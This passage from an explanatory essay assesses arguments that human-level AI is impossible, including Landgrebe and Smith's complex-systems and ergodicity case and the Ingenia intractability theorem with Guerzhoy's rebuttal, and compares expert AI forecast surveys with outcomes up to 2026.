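They thought even a robot that only moves goods would need some of this ability, because it would have to understand people's instructions and warnings.

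They gave three reasons for the first step. One was that conversation fits no known type of model. Many models of random processes assume the Markov property, which means the next step depends only on the present state, whereas a reply can depend on something said half an hour earlier. Another was that conversations vary so much that nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine. The third was that people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine could not learn it from their words.

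The standard solution to the Markov problem is to count the whole conversation so far as the present state. Language models do this, up to a limit on how much text they can take in at once. The variety of conversations is a better objection. Landgrebe and Smith have since remarked that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. If each turn allows a thousand sensible replies, four turns allow a trillion conversations, which is more than the stars in the Milky Way. But nobody has heard more than a tiny fraction of these conversations. People manage because a new conversation usually resembles old ones, and a machine can use the same resemblance.

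In their 2019 paper "There Is No Artificial General Intelligence", Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith expected machines to master conversation only in highly restricted contexts. Small talk with a stranger is not very restricted, and GPT-4.5 has since passed as human in five-minute conversations of that kind. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that chatbots cannot keep up a conversation that meets people's more demanding psychological needs. They may be right, but their original argument gave no reason to expect machines to get this far.

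### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book first published in 2022, extended the argument from conversation to the whole mind:

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To write that software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
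4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. AGI is therefore impossible.

They think the same reasoning rules out a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

Landgrebe and Smith define a "complex" system by seven features, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). A complex system's parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, and its behavior depends on its surroundings. It is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. It is also non-ergodic, meaning that its average behavior over time can differ from the average across all its possible states. The weather has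 all these features. Landgrebe and Smith contrast such systems with "logic systems", whose behavior engineers can predict from equations. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system as long as it stays under control.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. Their example of technical impossibility was controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. Researchers in California achieved this in December 2022, if one counts only the laser energy that reached the fuel. Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is mathematically impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

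### Ergodicity and the losing gamble

The mathematical core of the argument, as Landgrebe and Smith set it out in their October 2026 essay, is that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if its average over time along one path equals its average over all possible paths. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average along a single path as the path gets longer, and E[X] is the average over all paths. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll once.

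Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5 percent per round. But anyone who keeps playing will win about half the rounds and lose the other half. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent. The table gives the results for players who start with $100.

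| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

The average rises because a few very lucky players become enormously rich. After 100 rounds, only about 14 percent of players have more than they started with. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge their own chances.

### From averages to learning

Landgrebe and Smith use this to cast doubt on machine learning. Suppose a model *f* trains on *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct output *y*. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. The training error is the average loss on those examples:

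R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*)].

Developers really want to know the true error, which is the expected loss on new cases:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

Learning theory connects a model's error rate on old cases to its error rate on new ones if both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution. The connection is simplest when developers test a finished model on fresh examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by five percentage points or more is under 1.4 percent.

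That guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes, which researchers call a distribution shift. A program that checks house plans might make a mistake on 1 percent of terraced houses and 11 percent of barn conversions. In an office where 90 percent of plans are for terraced houses and the rest are for barn conversions, it is wrong 2 percent of the time. If those proportions are reversed, it is wrong 10 percent of the time. If it has never been given plans for a houseboat, its record with houses and barns guarantees nothing about how well it will check them.

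Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machine learning cannot produce AGI. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so a machine will always meet some situations that its training distribution did not cover. A low training error therefore never guarantees good performance in the world.

Non-ergodicity does not imply a distribution shift, however. Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent. They pick one at random and toss it forever. The average over all possible runs is 50 percent heads, but each run settles at either 90 or 10, so the process is not ergodic. Yet anyone who watches a hundred tosses can tell which coin it is and predict later tosses well, because the coin never changes. The gamble is also easy to model, since a few lines of code can reproduce it exactly. Its typical growth rate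 is constant, and a player can find it by averaging the logarithms of the factors.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack recurring patterns. The argument then depends on whether human life has patterns that a program can learn, which the theorem about averages does not settle. Human life clearly has some, since people have trained programs to translate.

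Even where distributions shift, the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a machine must fail. No theorem guarantees that an architect who has only designed houses can design a houseboat, but a good one probably could. People also have only past experience to guide them in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", but evolution and childhood both prepare the brain. Their answer also makes their argument harder to defend, because if a physical system can cope without a guarantee, they have to explain why a computer couldn't.

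Jonathan Simon doubts that people cope as well as this answer suggests. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveler packs both sunscreen and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters elect con men. People "muddle through" with rules of thumb, many of which a computer could easily follow. They don't cope either if coping means mastering complex systems. If it only means muddling through, a machine may not need a complete model to do it.

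### Simulating a brain

Some of their opponents argue from physics that human-level AI must be possible in principle. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which states that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The original Church-Turing thesis covers only what people can do by following instructions. Deutsch's principle covers nature itself, and because nature is quantum mechanical, it needs a quantum computer. The argument then runs:

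1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Quantum mechanics determines how an isolated system changes. If its state at the start is ψ(0), its state at time *t* is ψ(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ) ψ(0), where ħ is a constant of nature and *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy.
3. A universal quantum computer can calculate this as accurately as anyone likes.
4. A computer can therefore, in principle, do whatever the brain does.

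Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also argue that a simulation would need inputs nobody could supply: *H* and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around the brain that affects it. Finally, they say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

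Deutsch's principle is unproved, so the argument from it shows only that nothing in known physics rules out a simulation of the brain. The brain's full quantum state would also take too many numbers to write down. Just 300 particles with two possible states each take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would not have to write them down, but somebody would still have to measure the brain. But nobody has shown that a simulation needs every particle. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power are based on signals between nerve cells, which are far fewer than the brain's particles.

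The third answer is weak because a human architect is also one path of a non-ergodic system and cannot predict an open environment, but still designs houses. A simulation that did the same would be human-level AI at that job.

Landgrebe and Smith also write that their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, because they deny only that anyone can obtain the necessary models in practice. This makes their claim weaker than the comparison with perpetual motion suggests. Physics forbids a perpetual motion machine no matter what anyone knows, but the obstacle they describe is a lack of knowledge, which a new method could overcome.

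Other opponents rely on a theorem about neural networks. Under the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function and any margin of error, some network with a single inner layer stays within that margin for every input in a bounded range. Roughly, a pair of units can produce a bump at any chosen place, and enough bumps of the right heights can trace any curve. They argue that if intelligent behavior is a function from situations to actions, some network should come close to it.

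Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find this network. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a bounded range, and that intelligent behavior may not be a fixed function. The point about training is correct and important, because the theorem shows that networks are flexible enough, which doesn't help a developer who can't find the right weights. The point about fixed functions is less convincing, because a change in circumstances can be part of the input. For example, an architect may keep using the same method to find out what clients want even as clients' tastes change.

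### What a proof of impossibility requires

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, who taught at the same university as Smith, objects that nobody has proved step 4 of the book's argument. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, contrasts it with Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof works by contradiction:

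1. Suppose a program called Checker could always tell whether a given program stops when it receives its own text as input.
2. Write another program, Contrary, that takes a program's text and asks Checker about it. If Checker answers that the program stops, Contrary runs forever. Otherwise Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. If Checker answers that it stops, it runs forever, and if Checker answers that it runs forever, it stops.
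4. Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

This covers every possible Checker, including those using mathematics nobody has invented yet. The book offers nothing similar for models of complex systems. Rapaport notes that its key passages say no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model such systems, and that it appeals to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no future mathematics will. Great physicists can be wrong about this, just as a physicist working before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus might well have thought it impossible to describe continuously changing motion exactly.

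Rapaport also complains that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can predictively model. If "complex" means that, step 4 is true by definition, but step 5 assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, that nobody can model the brain. If "complex" only means having the seven features, step 5 is plausible, but step 4 needs a proof.

Step 2 is at least as doubtful. Rapaport compares it to arguing that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. AI needs to do what people do, but it may not have to work the way a brain does. Even a model of the brain could leave out a good deal, just as a balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of gas.

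Jonathan Simon makes a related point about hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict days ahead exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like a real one. Similarly, it may be impossible to predict every choice a particular architect will make, but still possible to build a machine that makes equally good choices.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument never required a perfect emulation. They said that nobody can model, at any level of accuracy, how even a foraging parrot handles a new situation. This answers the objection that they demanded perfection, but it makes their claim much easier to refute, because a machine that handles new situations reasonably well would now count against it. GPT-6 Astra does this when it works out the rules of a game it has never seen, though only in games whose rules stay fixed.

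The history of language models also counts against step 3. Their developers had no mathematical model that predicted how people use language, and they had to test each trained model to find out what it could do. Engineers can evidently build a system before they can predict its behavior.

### Sequences that no machine has seen

The second edition of the book, published in 2025, adds material on practical intelligence, which is skill that people use unconsciously. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could ever provide the data to train a machine in it. This claim is similar to Denning's about tacit knowledge and can be answered the same way, by pointing out that sensors can record skilled work.

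In their 2026 essay, they also make a testable prediction. They concede that the faults auditors have found in benchmarks don't show that AGI is impossible, only that high scores are poor evidence for it. But they predict that better tests, with constantly renewed data kept out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, the claim that models cannot handle new inputs was already false when it was made. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, while a very large training set contains only around 10¹⁴ tokens. Most longer sentences that a user types are therefore new to the model, and it usually handles them well enough.

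Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences that follow no pattern in the training data. They cite the Apple researchers' Tower of Hanoi experiment, in which models failed on long versions of a familiar puzzle. But six weeks after the date on their essay, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and no training data could have contained that proof. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules, so success there is no evidence about open-ended human affairs. That would make their prediction consistent with the proof, but narrower. The weak results on freelance commissions and on Epoch AI's own work fit the narrower version, but the scores on freelance commissions have risen about sixfold since the benchmark came out, which one would not expect if the obstacle were mathematical.

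They still consider AI useful. They describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output, a use close to the assistant role.

### The engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating human-level AI by learning from human data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem. Their argument is only about learning. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, and so that human-level AI is possible in principle.

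They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. The situations are strings of *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complicated they can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviors that people might show in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

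Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something humanlike in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(*n*) is a small margin. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

They make the task as easy for her as they can:

- Her data contain no errors and no bias.
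- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does the job definitely exists.
- She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success, δ(*n*), is not negligible.
- Her program only has to be slightly better than chance.

"Not negligible" means that the margin over chance shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose *n* is 100, there are 1,000 possible behaviors, and 10 of them are humanlike in each situation. Chance is then 1 percent. If the margin is 1/*n*², or 0.01 percent, a program that behaves like a person 1.01 percent of the time is good enough. They argue that if even finding such a program is intractable, building a real humanlike mind from messy data must be harder.

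### The Ingenia theorem

The proof uses a reduction, a standard technique in computer science. To show that a problem is hard, one shows that a fast method for solving it would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. Here the other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each a string *x* of *n* binary digits with a label *y* that is 0 or 1, and a size limit *k*. They also receive a promise that one of two things is true:

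- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts the label correctly every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most *k* predicts it with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For large *n*, this is almost exactly ½.

The task is to tell which is true. This can be hard even though one program is always right and the alternative is little better than tossing a coin. Labels can follow a simple rule and still look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, just as a message in a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key.

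In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists think no such method exists. A method is "fast" here if its number of steps grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, rather than like 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second finishes *n*³ steps in a billionth of a second and 2ⁿ steps in about 40 million years.

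The reduction works as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string *x* as a situation and its label *y* as the behavior, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run her method many times. Test each program it produces on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the case is Perfect, a suitable program exists, so each run has a reasonable chance of finding one that beats chance. Even if only one run in 100 succeeds, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 percent.
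5. If the case is Chance, no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than ½, so the best one won't either.
6. The best program's score therefore reveals which case it is. Her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which nobody can do if NP-hard problems have no fast solution.
7. So she has no such method.

van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly learn each part and quickly put the parts together, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

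### Hard in general and hard in particular

The reduction is sound, but it does not prove the claimed result. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the part of the proof that corresponds to step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only needs to learn human behavior, but the reduction gives it examples from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behavior very well and still fail on those examples. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists already believed.

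Guerzhoy replaces "human behavior" in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would equally show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example: the same proof would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is easy however large the pictures are. This second example avoids a possible objection to the first, that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size while the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complicated.

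He compares the mistake to a confusion about a well-known problem called SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, each of which offers alternatives, and the task is to find out whether all the conditions can hold at once. An architect might face these:

- The stairs move, or the kitchen faces south.
- The stairs stay, or the kitchen faces south.
- The kitchen does not face south, or there is a skylight.

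If the kitchen does not face south, the first condition requires the stairs to move and the second requires them to stay, which is impossible. So the kitchen faces south, and the third condition requires a skylight. The stairs can go anywhere.

Every condition in this list offers two alternatives, which makes it a 2-SAT problem. Ruling out one alternative forces the other, so a program only has to follow the chain of consequences, which is fast even with millions of conditions. If conditions offer three alternatives, ruling out one still leaves a choice between two. Each choice may lead to more choices, and with 100 yes-or-no decisions, a program may have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

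SAT is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every possible list, but the architect's list may still be easy. Likewise, the Ingenia theorem shows that learning is hard for some distributions. To show that human behavior is hard to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that it is one of those distributions.

There is good reason to doubt proofs that machines can't learn to match human behavior, because that behavior has a great deal of structure. People mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves. Learning methods also have inductive biases, which means they find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same small features everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Children presumably have biases that suit human behavior,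 since they learn it from a limited number of examples. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find biases that make AGI learnable, but no one has proved that finding them is impossible.

Language models also seem to pass the theorem's very low test. Predicting the next word of human text is a simple case of learning what people do in a situation. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would be right once in 100,000 attempts, and real models do thousands of times better. They generally improve when they can see more of the preceding text, even though this makes the situation more complicated. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that existing systems fail even this test. It is more reasonable to take the models' success as a sign that human language is not one of the worst cases.

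Even a correct version of the theorem would be about resemblance to people, not ability. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without playing like a person. The theorem also limits Dr. Ingenia to examples of what people do, whereas a system that learns to prove theorems by reinforcement learning also learns from its own attempts, which a computer checks for correctness.

### Attempts at repair

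The proof covers only distributions from which a computer can quickly draw examples. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. But it still allows far too much, including strings of letters that no person would ever produce and labels that come from a cipher.

A more promising way to repair the proof would be to find human behavior that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble a message, but they can't do much of this in their heads. They write down the intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, and no one would expect a human-level AI to. Programmers have also already written code for most of the complicated algorithms people use, so a computer can run them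 without learning them from examples.

Later papers in cognitive science still cite the theorem as proof that learning from human data cannot produce human-level AI, but repeating the result does not fix its proof. A repaired proof would have to define "humanlike" mathematically and then show that humanlike behavior is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

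## What experts have predicted, and how their predictions fared, 1973 to 2026

Nobody has proved that human-level AI is impossible or inevitable, so people often ask AI researchers what they expect. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, was one of the first to do this systematically. In a poll published in 1973, he asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach the intelligence of a human adult. Most thought it would take more than 20 years, and the largest group chose "more than 50 years". This was the last option, so the poll did not distinguish people who expected success in 2030 from people who expected it never to happen.

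### Who answers "never"

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* describes an informal poll at a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth project. The organizers asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent of respondents said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen.

These figures are weak evidence of what experts thought. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, does not know how many people answered. Muehlhauser has pointed out that many were probably college students, and that respondents may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Someone who thought a computer could do any job but would never feel anything might well have answered "never".

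"Never" was a much rarer answer when the question was about work. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Only about 4 percent said the chance would never reach 50 percent, and about 16 percent said it would never reach 90 percent. People in the second group may think such machines are possible but doubt that anyone can be 90 percent sure of them.

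The fall from 41 percent to 4 percent probably reflects differences between the surveys rather than a change in expert opinion over six years. Müller and Bostrom asked about professions, not "every aspect" of intelligence, and some of their 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, which few people who think AGI can't be built would attend.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views about the dangers would be no more likely than others to answer. The organizers still advise readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

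Each researcher gives three points, such as the years by which the chance of some achievement will be 10, 50 and 90 percent. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and averages the curves. The published headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent, not a typical researcher's answer. If half the researchers were 90 percent sure of success by 2047 and half gave it a 10 percent chance, the headline date would be 2047, although none of them put the chance by that year at 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment.

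AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, which always climb toward 100 percent over time. A researcher who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that machines will never match people therefore gets a curve on which machines eventually match people.

The surveys asked about human-level performance in two ways:

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
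|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the columns is odd. The first gives the date when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second gives the date when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers expected the second milestone 69 years after the first.

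Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, but the AI Impacts survey asked only whether the machines "could be built", not whether anyone would use them. The gap between the dates also surprised the survey's organizers.

Earlier questions may partly explain this. The researchers who were asked about occupations had just given dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. That probably made them think of difficult cases. The word "task" may also suggest something short and self-contained, like drawing a staircase, while "architect" suggests working with clients and builders and making decisions over two years.

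The wording of the question changed the predicted date much more than a year of rapid progress did. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers expected machines to match people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The same survey can therefore support opposite headlines. Researchers expected machines to match people around the middle of the century when asked about tasks, but when asked about occupations, they thought it more likely than not that some jobs would still be beyond machines in 2100.

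### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The question covered only current approaches and had no date, so a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of them thought AGI was impossible, or even far off. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning training was only a few months old when the report came out, and someone who regarded it as new may have meant only that larger versions of GPT-4 were unlikely to lead to AGI. Later events have supported that view fairly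 well.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026, its panel came to a similar judgment about scaling. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that scaling has become too expensive. It expects further progress to come mainly from better algorithms and from letting models, including smaller ones, reason for longer.

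The panel made a forecast about methods and did not conclude that general AI is out of reach. Its 12 members would have had trouble agreeing on that conclusion. They include Toby Walsh, who is sure that an eight-year-old can still do things GPT-6 Astra can't, and Peter Norvig, who, together with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Twelve days later, OpenAI published the record showing that its pretraining had sped up sharply.

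### An 80 percent chance of AGI this century

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked more precisely about this century. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must meet three conditions:

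- It is commercially available.
- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

To count as AGI, a system would have to be better than nine out of ten architects at nearly all their desk work, but it would not have to do physical tasks such as climbing into a roof. A system that excelled at every other desk job but was only average among professional poetry translators would not be AGI.

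The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system existed. The institute also asked when this would happen if it happened at all. The median answers were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives the overall chances:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
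| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that is the median only if we assume AGI will arrive this century. Without that assumption, the estimated chance of AGI passes 50 percent in about 2057.

Even these figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose there were only three experts:

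| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40 percent, but the median of the experts' overall estimates is only 10 percent. This is an extreme example. If the experts who were surest of AGI also expected it soonest, the same person would be in the middle on both questions, and multiplying the medians would give exactly the median overall estimate. The real panel is probably closer to this second case, since people who expect rapid progress also tend to expect it to reach AGI.

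The remaining 20 percent includes the chance that machines will never match people, but it also covers other outcomes, such as AGI arriving in 2110. A system could exist but cost six times as much as the people it might replace, or a government could keep it off the market. Most of the panelists might refuse to call a system AGI because of a single occupation it couldn't master. A war or another catastrophe could stop the research or prevent the panel from judging the result. Few of the experts can have put the whole 20 percent on "never", so the median chance of that is presumably well below 20 percent.

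### AI as an assisting technology

In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP described three possible states of the world at the end of 2030. In "slow progress", AI is a "capable assisting technology". It can automate basic research tasks, book a week's family holiday and do about half the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. Novelists still have to rewrite its books heavily, and real scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. In "rapid progress", AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops cures for cancer independently. A "moderate" scenario falls between the two.

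The institute first reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28 percent chance and the rapid one 23 percent. But it had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 28 percent for the slow scenario, if they expect that share of the panel to be hard to impress and call the progress slow.

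One of the report's authors defended the method, arguing that predictions of other people's judgments can draw on the wisdom of crowds. That may justify asking the question, but it does not make the answers probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute accepted the objection and changed its wording.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario, the slowest on the list, assumed a good deal of progress. The author replied that the experts only had to choose the best match. Some experts thought the slow scenario had already come true, while one critic thought it described something close to AGI. By late 2026 AI had clearly gone beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, where people no longer produce almost all the breakthroughs. The scenario still fits most design work well.

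### Forecasts that have come due

The clearest misjudgment was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median estimate was about 2054. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, the same month that OpenAI's system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

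Todd's review compares several other forecasts with what happened:

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
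| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

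Todd's own forecasts were too low partly because of a mistake about percentages. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a score rise two points and expects another two will predict far too little progress.

Forecasts made in 2026 may also have been too slow. In the spring, the median LEAP expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Under the simplest version of METR's formula, Astra's time horizon in November implies that it can already complete tasks of around ten hours at that success rate.

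*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the yearly chance stayed constant, that implies only about a 7 percent chance by September 2026. Todd had independently given 7 percent for the end of 2027. Events with a 7 percent chance do happen, but the forecasters who were too low on mathematics were also too low on programming, revenue and time horizons, so they were probably not just unlucky.

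A few people foresaw the advances in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted them in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, gives almost the opposite impression. By September it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. Those four were Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only forecast marked correct was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

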